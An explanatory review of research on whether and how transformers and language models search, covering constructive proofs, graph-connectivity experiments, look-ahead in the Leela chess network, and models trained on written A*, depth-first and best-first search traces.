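To determine whether the architecture prevents transformers from doing better, Kim and colleagues specified weights that make a transformer carry out each strategy exactly. Three layers are enough for greedy leaf sampling. The input is the record of the search so far, which lists each visited state followed by its reading and then its children.

1. The first layer marks each mention of a state as either a visit or an entry in a list of children. It can tell them apart by the punctuation, because one marker comes before every visited state and another before every list.
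2. In the second layer, each listed child looks back to the most recent reading, which belongs to its parent, and copies it. States that the search has visited receive a penalty that takes them out of the running.
3. The third layer gathers the copied readings at the end of the text and selects the state with the highest.

After step 2 of the example, the first layer would mark the root, A and C as visited. The second would assign 0.15 to B, 0.25 to D and 0.30 to each leaf of C, and the third would choose one of those leaves. Setting every reading to the same number makes the same network sample uniformly.

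Monte Carlo tree search takes twelve layers, because the network also has to count visits, add up readings and compute the formula. It writes out the whole path from the root to the chosen state, one state at a time, so its record can grow with the square of the number of steps. The record for greedy sampling grows only in proportion to them. (The proof covers the standard version of tree search, which doesn't skip explored branches.)

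The number of layers stays the same however long the search runs, because each pass only chooses the next branch and the text stores everything else.

The network's width, meaning how many numbers it stores for each token, must grow with the number of search steps, T. It is 10 + TB for greedy sampling and 26 + 7TB for tree search, where B is the largest number of children a state can have. For 50 steps on a binary tree, the widths are 110 and 726, which are modest for a language model. A network of fixed width can therefore run this construction only up to a certain number of steps.

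The proof also simplifies the transformer in three ways. It leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step. It uses hard attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the top score, whereas a real transformer takes a weighted mixture of all of them. And within each layer, it uses an arbitrary function of each token in place of the small network that normally processes it. Kim and colleagues argue that real components can approximate the last two as closely as desired, and all three simplifications are common in proofs of this kind. The theorems therefore show that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealized transformer, but not that training would find them.

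### Training small transformers to copy the strategies

To test whether training finds such weights, Kim and colleagues trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on records of the reference strategies' searches. The training data came from 100 runs on each of 200 problems, and the tests used new problems. On both hidden trees and small mazes with several rewards, the transformers closely matched their reference strategies on six measures, including the hit rate and how quickly the search found the best leaf.

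A transformer can score about as well as its reference while making different choices, so Kim and colleagues also compared the probabilities each gave to the possible next states. These agreed well for uniform and greedy leaf sampling, but differed much more for the strategies that move down from the root, including tree search. In the proof, the network writes out its path before choosing a state, but the training records left the path out, so the transformer had to work out the whole descent in one go. Some of the difference may also be harmless, since the order in which a search visits two equally good states often doesn't matter.

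The transformers also worked somewhat beyond their training conditions. Those trained on 50-step maze searches still followed their reference strategies reasonably well at up to 100 steps. They also worked with fewer rewarded leaves than in training. Performance fell as conditions moved further from the training data, and trees deeper than 6 were the hardest change. Kim and colleagues suspect that short context windows and small networks caused the decline, but did not test this.

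The proof shows that transformers can represent good strategies for this task, and the experiments show that ordinary training on the right data teaches much smaller ones to perform at the same level. Qwen3-8B's shortfall therefore comes from what it has learned. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3-8B, because the small transformers were given a numbered list of the frontier at every step, while Qwen3-8B had to reconstruct it from the conversation. The training experiments are therefore little evidence about whether transformers can learn to keep track of a frontier. The proof does show that they can represent this step, since its network identifies the frontier without being given a list.

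(Later sections take up training on written solutions to puzzles and search within a single pass.)

### Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on search records

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further. They used a different task, in which the model starts at one academic paper and has to reach another. From each paper, it can move to other papers by the same co-authors. The model scores how promising its path looks, from 0 to 1, and picks the next paper. They trained it on searches in which Gemini 2.5 Flash worked with the tree search program. They tested Qwen3-8B before and after the training, both with the model choosing the next paper and with the program choosing it.

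| Who chooses the next paper | Original Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| Tree search program | 28.6% | 54.8% |

The hit rates in the table and their error margins are consistent with 11, 12, 21 and 23 successes in a test of 42 pairs of papers. Fine-tuning improves the hit rate substantially, but the program beats the model's own choices by only one or two pairs, which could easily be chance.

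Kim and colleagues conclude that targeted training unlocks search ability the model already had, but the bottom row of the table suggests another explanation. In that row, the program chose the next paper both before and after fine-tuning, so the rise from 28.6% to 54.8% can't have come from the model choosing better. Qwen3-8B must have become better at scoring paths, perhaps by learning from Gemini which papers are likely to be close to the target. Better scores would also have helped when the model made its own choices. The experiment shows that training on search records makes the model more useful in a search, but it doesn't show whether the model got better at choosing the next state. Kim and colleagues also didn't report results for a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the hidden binary trees, where the original had done no better than chance.

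### Larger models on related tasks

None of this shows that much larger models choose at random, and two related experiments from 2026 had mixed results. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden tree of 772 states, each with its own reward. Three of the six branches at the root are traps, where rewards start well but barely improve. In the other three, rewards start slightly lower but rise steadily to the maximum. The table gives the best reward found, as a share of that maximum.

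| Searcher | 36 queries | 48 queries | 60 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Simple program | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The simple program picks frontier states at random, strongly favoring those whose parents scored well. GPT-5 is a far stronger model in general, but it did no better than Qwen3-8B at the two smaller budgets. Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B on this task, so its poor results with reasoning on the binary trees don't generalize to this task, even for the same model.

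The models often picked a branch and followed it to the bottom, regardless of the rewards along the way. A good branch overtakes a trap by its second state, so exposing the traps would take only 12 queries, two in each of the six branches. When JafariRaviz and colleagues split GPT-5's 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.94. Twelve queries are just enough to reach the end of a good branch, so the split gave GPT-5 four chances to pick one. GPT-5 could evidently follow a branch, but was too slow to abandon a bad one in a single long run. These runs used minimal reasoning, so they are weak evidence of what the model could do with more.

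*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on hidden grid maps, where they had to find tasks and complete them in the required order. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. GPT-4.1, one of the models in the binary tree test, succeeded in 63% of runs. Adding one sentence that told it to prioritize exploration raised that to 80%. In a separate comparison, giving it a structured record of what it had seen and done raised its success rate from 63% to 92.6% and cut the average length of its successful runs from 93 steps to 66. Much of GPT-4.1's trouble on these maps therefore came from losing track of the search and not exploring enough unprompted.

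A perfect score on the maps doesn't predict a model's hit rate on hidden trees, because the allowed moves and the goals differ. On a map, the model can move only to a neighboring cell and needs to finish the tasks. In a hidden tree, it can jump to any frontier state and has to find the single best leaf among several decent ones.

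## Search inside a single pass: graph connectivity and chess look-ahead

In the hidden-tree experiments, the text contained a record of the search. A model that has to answer immediately has no such record, and if it searched only one step per layer, it could not follow a path with more steps than it has layers. Transformers can search further because each layer processes every position in the input at the same time.

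### Merging sets of reachable vertices

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues gave small transformers a graph as a list of edges (one-way connections between points called vertices), along with a start and a goal. In a single pass, the network had to output the next vertex on a path to the goal. Networks that learned the task stored, for each vertex, the set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. If vertex 3 is in vertex 1's set, the next layer can add all of vertex 3's set to vertex 1's set.

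For example, suppose eight vertices form a path, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8. The table shows the sets for three of them if every merge is as large as possible.

| After layer | Vertex 1's set | Vertex 3's set | Vertex 5's set | Greatest reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 1 step |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 | 2 steps |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 8 | 4 steps |
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 3 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 7 steps, the whole path |

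The first layer reads the edges, and each later layer can double the number of steps the model can search. A model with L layers can therefore search up to 2^(L−1) steps, which is 8 for four layers and 32 for six.

This procedure extends paths from every vertex at once, including vertices irrelevant to the question, which takes a lot of computation. It has no frontier and never backtracks from a dead end. In one experiment, the inputs were 128 tokens long and the network had six layers. Each layer compares every token with every other, which makes 16,384 comparisons per layer and about 98,000 in total. An edge takes up at least two tokens, so the graph has at most 64 edges, and breadth-first search needs to examine each edge only once. The transformer therefore makes at least 1,500 times as many comparisons, but it needs only six sequential steps.

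The method also needs the whole graph in the input. In chess or the Game of 24, a network would have to generate the states before it could merge anything.

To identify the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed the network's attention weights (how much information one position takes from another) one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to find out which vertices each important weight depended on. In almost all the graphs they examined, they could trace an unbroken series of merges along the path from start to goal, which they could not do in an untrained network.

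### Which training graphs worked

Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a network must search from the start before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. They made training graphs in three ways:

- "Naive" graphs had random edges. Their lookahead was usually one or two, and almost never more than six.
- "Star" graphs had several chains running outward from the start, with the goal at the end of one of them.
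- "Balanced" graphs began with a chain of a chosen length from start to goal. Saparov and colleagues added decoy chains at least as long, then further vertices and edges, so that a network could not find the answer by counting connections. Every lookahead up to 20 was equally common.

Each network trained on 883 million examples. The one trained on naive graphs did badly even at a lookahead of five, which was rare in its training data. The one trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of all three kinds. When Saparov and colleagues limited the balanced graphs to a lookahead of 12, the network could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Its merges were often smaller than they could have been, probably because the training graphs required fewer than six layers.

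### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random starting points, each on 236 million balanced examples. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that reached 99.5% accuracy in training fell almost to zero.

Larger models did not fix this. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, they were quicker to reach a plateau where training tends to stall, but not consistently quicker to get past it. Repeating the experiment with a model design closer to that of current language models gave the same result.

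Saparov and colleagues then let the networks search in written steps. In the depth-first version, the input listed the vertices visited so far and the network had to name the next one, backtracking when necessary. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried. In a version called selection-inference, a four-layer network alternated between choosing a visited vertex that still had an unvisited child and naming such a child. As in the hidden-tree proof, neither network needed more layers for longer searches.

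Even so, both versions became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Larger models learned depth-first search from fewer examples, but they used more computation in total because each example took much more. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training.

### An exact limit and a tempting shortcut

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Edges run both ways, and the network must determine whether a path joins each pair of vertices. The input for each vertex is a list of its neighbors. A graph's diameter is the number of steps on the shortest path between its two most distant connected vertices.

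Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity for every graph of diameter up to 3^L. Each vertex starts with a set containing itself and its neighbors. At each layer, a vertex can merge its set with any other vertex's set that overlaps it, which triples its reach. On the eight-vertex path, vertex 1 starts with {1, 2} and vertex 3 with {2, 3, 4}. Both sets contain vertex 2, so after one layer vertex 1's set is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Vertex 7's set is then {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, which also contains vertex 4, so the second layer merges the two sets and covers the whole path.

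They also proved that 3^L is the largest diameter such a network can handle if its weights are not negative, because any choice of those weights gives a wrong answer on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. The limit also held for their trained networks, whose weights could be negative. Two layers gave reliable answers for vertices up to 9 steps apart, and three layers up to 27.

A network can be able to run the algorithm and still learn something else. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains, even though those chains have a diameter of 9, the most that two layers can handle.

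The networks had partly learned to classify two vertices as connected if both have many neighbors. This shortcut works on typical random graphs, where most vertices with many neighbors belong to the same large cluster, but it fails on graphs with two separate, tightly knit groups.

Ye and colleagues traced the shortcut to training graphs that were too wide for the network. When two connected vertices are more than 3^L steps apart, the algorithm cannot find the connection, so training favors the shortcut. When trained only on graphs of diameter 9 or less, the ordinary two-layer transformer learned a solution that also worked on the separate chains. Including a small share of wider graphs did no harm, but networks trained only on short distances failed on longer ones.

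### Connectivity without search

Some shortcuts are exact. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained each network on a single graph that never appeared in the input. The network received two vertices and predicted whether the second was reachable from the first, so it had to learn the graph from thousands of such examples.

Four-layer networks could tell almost perfectly whether one vertex was reachable from another on two-dimensional grids whose edges all run up or to the right. In such a grid, a vertex is reachable if it is neither lower nor further left than the starting point. A network that has learned coordinates for the vertices can therefore compare two pairs of numbers instead of searching.

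No single set of coordinates works as well for separate chains. With ten chains, accuracy on new pairs stayed near 60% for 50 vertices and 80% for 100, even in larger models. Accuracy rose with longer chains, reaching nearly 100% with 200 vertices or more. Roy and Saparov attribute the improvement to the greater number of connected pairs in the training data.

We can infer little from these results about the networks that read a graph from their input, because the task depends on what a network has stored in its weights. The results do show that a correct answer about connectivity is weak evidence of search.

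### Architecture or training

Saparov and colleagues were pessimistic mainly about whether transformers learn to search during training, since the architecture can represent a solution. By their account of the algorithm, eight layers can reach 128 steps, far more than the longest path in a graph of 31 vertices. Most training runs on larger graphs still did not find a solution.

For the same reason, Ye and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for the failure. The networks were already capable of solving the balanced graphs, which Saparov and colleagues had designed to make shortcuts useless, and there was no shortage of data. That leaves a difficulty in training, which might depend on the order of the examples as well as their content. Saparov and colleagues mixed easy and hard graphs from the beginning, and they suggest a curriculum that starts with easy problems as one possible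 remedy. A proof in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a curriculum, starting with trees one level deep.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two layers are enough for written depth-first search. The first layer copies information from the preceding token, so that each edge and each past move can be read at a single position. One part of the second layer gives a high score to every unvisited child of the current vertex, and the other part gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from. The network therefore goes back only when the current vertex has no unvisited children. In the seven-state problem at the start of this report, a search that has gone from S to A to C finds no children at C, so A gets the highest score. Back at A, the earlier visit to C cancels C's score, and the search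 moves on to D.

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can find this solution. They trained the network on shuffled labelings of one small graph, a hub with several dead ends. The network's error then approaches zero on every graph with the same number of vertices. In a test on 300 random 16-vertex graphs, it eventually chose a correct move in every state.

This is a strong but incomplete reply to the claim that standard training cannot teach depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second by hand and chose the starting values of the rest, whereas Saparov and colleagues' networks had to learn everything. The width of Ma and Sojoudi's network must also grow with the number of vertices.

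A model can combine written steps with search inside each pass. Ma and Sojoudi show that before writing its next move, a network with k layers (at least three) can check whether a child leads to the goal within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. This look-ahead can keep the model from writing out a dead end if the goal is close enough. It may not help at all when the goal is further away, so it does not guarantee a shorter search in the worst case.

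### Look-ahead in a chess network

In all of these experiments, researchers trained networks on a task that was mostly search. The developers of Leela Chess Zero wanted it to play chess well, so it is a better test of whether look-ahead develops in a network built for another purpose. Its network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as one of 64 tokens. It normally works with a Monte Carlo tree search program, and it learned by predicting which moves that kind of search would prefer. Without the search program, the network can choose moves in a single pass and still play well enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

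Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without its search program. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, each with one best line of play. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues call these the first, second and third moves.

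If the network looks ahead, the values it computes for h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6. To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed one detail of the position, ran the network again, and copied the values for a single square from the second run into the first. Copying the layer 10 values for the third move's destination had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares, the equivalent drop was to about 37%.

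They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in it to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal values identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random weights.

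These results are good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move when it chooses the present one. The results apply to difficult positions that Leela gets right. The effects were weaker when the opponent did not reply by capturing the piece that had just moved.

### One line or several

Following one line is not search, as ChosunOne objected on LessWrong. To search, the network would have to represent at least two continuations and choose between them based on what happens later in each. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether it does this.

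Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 positions in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the third move's destination square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so the continuations of both moves seem to affect the decision. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in longer puzzles, but the trace of the seventh was faint, and that move is probably close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

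The evidence that the network compares lines is weaker than it may sound. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the others. The network could score each line separately and compare them only at the end. Cruz's examination of the layer 12 component is consistent with this, since the component seemed to handle the two lines independently. Scoring several lines side by side and picking the best is part of what a search program does, but these experiments don't show the network abandoning a line and returning to an earlier position, or working through several replies by the opponent. Cruz also could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

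Leela may look ahead even when it chooses the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. In these puzzles, too, they found the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported.

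Many of the solutions were sacrifices, and the late layers tended to replace them with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the values in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The late layers are usually right, since the full network is far stronger than one stopped at an earlier layer. But in these positions, a general preference for safety outweighed a solution the network had already found. The search program could recover the right move, but it needed more search than it would have with the second-to-last layer's preferences.

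Leela is evidence that a transformer can develop look-ahead within a single pass. It is weaker evidence that chatbots can, because Leela learned from the results of tree search and receives the whole board in a fixed format.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some language models, called latent reasoning models, gain extra depth by running the same layers many times before they produce a token. They keep their intermediate results as hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between layers, instead of writing them out. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tested one such model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, on 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They ran its repeated layers 30 times and recorded its preferred answer after every round. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three rounds and then switched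 to a different final answer, which Cui and Ye call backtracking. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was correct 52% of the time, compared with about a third if the model had switched at random. Cases with a switch were also 34% more accurate than the rest. This shows that a model can revise a preference without writing anything, but it is only weak evidence of search. All four options were in the question from the start, so the model had no new states to generate and no earlier state to return to. A gradual change in its probabilities could also produce the same pattern.

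## Models trained to write out a search: mazes, Sokoban and chess

Researchers can also train a model on transcripts of a search program, so that it learns to write down every state, dead end and backtrack. The transcripts record how much searching the program did on each problem, so researchers can compare the model directly with the algorithm it copied. Several papers report that the model visited fewer states or wrote fewer tokens than the algorithm, but not that it used less computation.

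### Copying A*

In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on logs of A* searches. A log has one entry for each state that A* adds to the frontier and another for each state it removes. In a maze, the entry "create 1 1 c1 c2" means that A* has added the cell at coordinates (1, 1), which the heuristic puts one step from the goal, and that the path to the cell took two steps. The solution follows the log. The models learned only this notation and no ordinary language.

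For comparison, Lehnert and colleagues trained other models on the solutions alone. On 30 × 30 mazes, a model with 15 million parameters trained on logs did better than one with 175 million trained on solutions alone, unless the training set was very large. The logs helped most on the largest mazes.

The harder test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each puzzle had only two boxes on a 7 × 7 grid, but some A* logs still ran to almost 100,000 tokens. Lehnert and colleagues kept only puzzles with logs of up to 10,000 tokens, and trained each model on 100,000 of these puzzles.

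They then tried to shorten the searches. The model wrote 32 searches for each training puzzle. If the shortest ended in an optimal solution and was shorter than the original log, it replaced that log in the training data. Three rounds of this resulted in the model they call Searchformer. The table gives results on 200 new puzzles, where a puzzle counts as solved if any of 64 attempts produced an optimal solution.

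| Training data | Parameters | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| A* logs | 45 million | 90.8% |
| A* logs, then three rounds of shortening | 45 million | 93.7% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 92.2% |

On the puzzles it solved optimally, Searchformer wrote an average of 3,094 tokens of search, about 27% fewer than the average of 4,222 in the A* logs for the same puzzles. It beat A* in this sense, but A* doesn't need to write a log to search. A* does a small amount of arithmetic for each log entry, whereas Searchformer runs a network with millions of parameters for every token.

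A* also solved every puzzle in a single run, because Lehnert and colleagues included only puzzles it could solve. Searchformer had 64 attempts at each, or roughly 200,000 tokens per puzzle at the average attempt length.

A shorter log also doesn't necessarily mean a better search, because the scoring checked only the final solution. Searchformer may have learned to pick more promising states or to leave out entries that a correct run of A* would contain, and either would shorten the log. Lehnert and colleagues describe the result as "still far from being competitive with symbolic solvers", meaning conventional search programs.

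### Learning from searches that fail

A* always reached the goal in Searchformer's training data. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on searches that often didn't. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target changes from puzzle to puzzle. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example of the format, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10:

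1. Multiply 2 by 5, which leaves 3 and 10. Adding them gives 13 and subtracting gives 7, so go back to the start.
2. Multiply 2 by 3, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 and 1, so go back again.
3. Add 2 and 3, which leaves 5 and 5. These add up to 10.

An ordinary worked solution would contain only the third line.

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 transcripts for puzzles with four numbers, using twelve variants of depth-first and breadth-first search. Every puzzle had a solution, but only 57% of the transcripts reached one. A 250-million-parameter model trained on them solved 51.27% of new puzzles. The same kind of model trained on 500,000 correct solutions solved about half as many (25.73%), even though it had seen more correct solutions. Each model had one attempt per puzzle, although a search takes far more text than a solution.

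The search model did slightly worse than the average of the twelve programs it had learned from. Its task was harder because it also had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers, and it made about two arithmetic errors per transcript.

Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the model's score by 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the method, and reduced the number of states it visited. Gandhi and colleagues then tested the improved models on 10,000 training puzzles that the original search had failed to solve. The models solved about 36% of them. They also solved about 4% of another 10,000 puzzles that none of the twelve programs could solve.

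These programs failed because they were built to skip parts of the search. One of the depth-first variants, for example, discards any state whose numbers add up to more than twice the target. Given 3, 7 and 11 and a target of 10, the only solution is 3 × 7 − 11. Multiplying 3 by 7 leaves 11 and 21, which add up to 32, so the program discards that state and misses the solution. Without such rules, a program would find every solution in a four-number puzzle after at most 1,152 complete sequences of moves. The model therefore improved on deliberately limited programs, but it also solved some puzzles that all of them missed, which is evidence that it learned to do more than repeat their transcripts.

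### One chess model with two kinds of search

Chess is too large to search exhaustively, so choosing which positions to search matters much more. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tested external search and in-context search with the same network. Their model, from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from text records of board games. For any chess position, it can list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning with each. It can also write out the position that follows a given move, which it did correctly at least 99.6% of the time, even on randomly generated boards.

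In the external version, a Monte Carlo tree search program decides which line to explore, and the model supplies the legal moves, new positions and estimates. This means the search doesn't need a separate program to implement the rules of chess. Each simulation adds at most one new position and calls the model at most once. Playing strength is measured on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

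| Simulations per move | Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | not given |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling adds about 50 points on average. AlphaZero used about 10,000 simulations per move, so the language model used at most a fifth as many.

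The difference from a conventional engine is much larger. Schultz and colleagues gave Stockfish two seconds per move, enough to examine 700,000 to 1.4 million positions. With 2,000 simulations, the language model was about as strong as Stockfish on its second-highest strength setting, which had an Elo of 3191, compared with 3474 at full strength. The model examined less than a three-hundredth as many positions but took about 365 times as long, on different hardware. They warn that their Elo figures come from a scale for fast games, which the model would be too slow to play.

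The count of positions per move also leaves out search done before the game. The model learned its estimates from Stockfish, which had analyzed most of the 3.1 billion training positions for one second each, or about a century of engine time spread over many computers. The model can examine so few positions partly because Stockfish had already examined a great many to produce the training data.

For the in-context version, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on written search trees. The prompt sets the depth of the tree (1 to 3 moves) and its breadth (2 to 5 alternatives at each position). The model evaluates the current position, picks the most promising moves, writes out the positions they lead to, and evaluates those. It then works backward, assuming each player will choose their best move. Schultz and colleagues left the deepest and broadest combination out of the training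 data because the trees were too long.

In one position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After an explicit search, in which it wrote out what would follow from its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. In a check on 5,980 positions, 99.6% of the search trees it wrote had the requested shape.

The in-context version played better as the written tree grew longer. The largest tree tested had a depth of 2 and a breadth of 4, which is only 4 + 16 = 20 positions beyond the current one. Schultz and colleagues plot Elo against tokens but don't state the values. They also stopped these games once one side had a decisive advantage, because this version sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. Its ratings therefore aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

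Monte Carlo tree search can follow a sharp line deeply and drop a poor one. In the written version, the prompt fixes the shape of the tree in advance, so the model chooses which moves go into it but can't decide to search one of them more deeply.

### Marking where each step came from

In a chess tree with a fixed shape, an entry's position shows which branch it belongs to. In a freer search, a model may go back to any earlier state, and the text often doesn't show which one. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) tested whether this matters by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to write best-first searches in two formats. One gives each move and the resulting state. The other also numbers the states and adds a parent pointer, the number of the state the move started from.

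The example below comes from their training data, with the notation simplified and the lines about blocked moves left out. The task is to cross a grid from row 7, column 6 (state 0) to row 5, column 2.

| Expansion | Plain format | With parent pointers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to (6,6) | from 0, up to 1 at (6,6) |
| 2 | up to (5,6) | from 1, up to 2 at (5,6) |
| 3 | left to (6,5) | from 1, left to 3 at (6,5) |
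| 4 | left to (6,4) | from 3, left to 4 at (6,4) |
| 5 | up to (5,4) | from 4, up to 5 at (5,4) |
| 6 | left to (5,3) | from 5, left to 6 at (5,3) |
| 7 | left to (5,2), the goal | from 6, left to 7 at (5,2), the goal |

The search backtracks at the third expansion. State 2 is next to a wall, so the move left starts from state 1. In the plain format, the model has to work out from the coordinates which state the move starts from, but with pointers it can read this directly.

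Pointers also help the model turn the finished search into a plan. From state 7, they lead back through 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 to 0. This path skips the dead end at state 2, and reversing it gives the plan "up, left, left, up, left, left".

Kang and colleagues used grid problems like this one, Sokoban with two boxes, and Blocks World, in which the model rearranges stacks of four to ten blocks. They trained the model on transcripts and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct plans but gave slightly less reward for longer searches.

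The baseline was an external best-first search with a heuristic from the same language model, which also went through both stages of training. The heuristic received only the current state, a possible move and the goal, while the program stored the frontier and carried out the moves. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average number of expansions after reinforcement learning.

| Method | Blocks World | Grid navigation | Sokoban |
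|---|---|---|---|
| External search | 99.8%, 8.56 | 100%, 16.99 | 99.1%, 64.08 |
| Plain trace | 97.3%, 8.25 | 94.9%, 14.80 | 85.9%, 63.54 |
| Trace with pointers | 100%, 7.31 | 100%, 14.28 | 89.6%, 52.82 |
| Pointers, invalid moves blocked | not tested | not tested | 98.9%, 54.70 |

With the plain format, the model solved fewer problems than external search on all three tasks, even though it had access to the whole search so far and the external heuristic did not. In many of these failures, the model reached the goal in its search but then wrote down the wrong plan, which Kang and colleagues call an extraction failure.

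Extraction failures made up 94% of the plain model's failures in grid navigation and 71% in Sokoban. By this measure, its searches had reached the goal in about 99.7% of the grids and 96% of the Sokoban levels. Pointers cut extraction failures in Sokoban from about 10% of all levels to under 5%, but they didn't help the search reach the goal more often. With pointers, it found a route in about 94% of levels. The check for the plain format was more lenient, because Kang and colleagues had to reconstruct the route from the states the model had visited. The higher success rate in Sokoban therefore seems to come from extracting the route more reliably after the search.

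Most of the remaining gap in Sokoban came from invalid moves, such as pushing a box into a wall, which the external program never makes. When Kang and colleagues blocked invalid moves as the model wrote them, its success rate rose from 89.6% to 98.9%, almost the same as external search. Blocking these moves only works with pointers, because a program can't check whether a move is valid without the state it starts from.

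A method could look efficient by failing on the hard problems if the average expansion counts leave out failed runs. Kang and colleagues don't say whether they do, but the error margins suggest so. External search stops after 200 expansions, and in Blocks World it failed on about two of 1,000 problems. Including those two runs would alone have produced a standard error of about 0.27, but the reported standard error is 0.18.

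If the same is true in Sokoban, the averages for the plain trace and for pointers alone leave out more than a tenth of the levels, probably including many of the hardest. The fairest comparison is between external search and pointers with invalid moves blocked, because both solved nearly the same share of levels. The written search used about 15% fewer expansions, but the error margins are wide, so the difference could be partly chance. The evidence is stronger in grid navigation, where both methods solved everything and the written search used 16% fewer expansions.

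Access to the whole search therefore seems to help a model choose better states to expand, if the text makes clear how the states are connected. Kang and colleagues tested both methods with only one small model and didn't compare either with a conventional program. The training transcripts came from rule-based searches that needed no language model.

### Problems larger than the training examples

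A model that has learned to write out searches may fail on problems larger than those it was trained on, whereas a program that can search a 10 × 10 grid can search a 20 × 20 one without any change. *Learning to search*, a blog post, reports results for small models trained on written breadth-first searches. In the training graphs, the shortest path from start to target had two to four steps. The best model was correct on 99.87% of new graphs of this kind. When the path had five or six steps, the models were correct only 24% to 42% of the time, and making them larger didn't help.

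The models still followed the rule for which state to expand next. Many of the errors came from listing the wrong neighbors in graphs larger than those in training. In other cases, the search was correct but the model wrote only the last five points of a six-point path. The longest paths in its training data had five points, so it had apparently learned how long an answer should be as well as how to trace one. This is also an extraction failure, so a model can search correctly and still be unreliable on longer problems.

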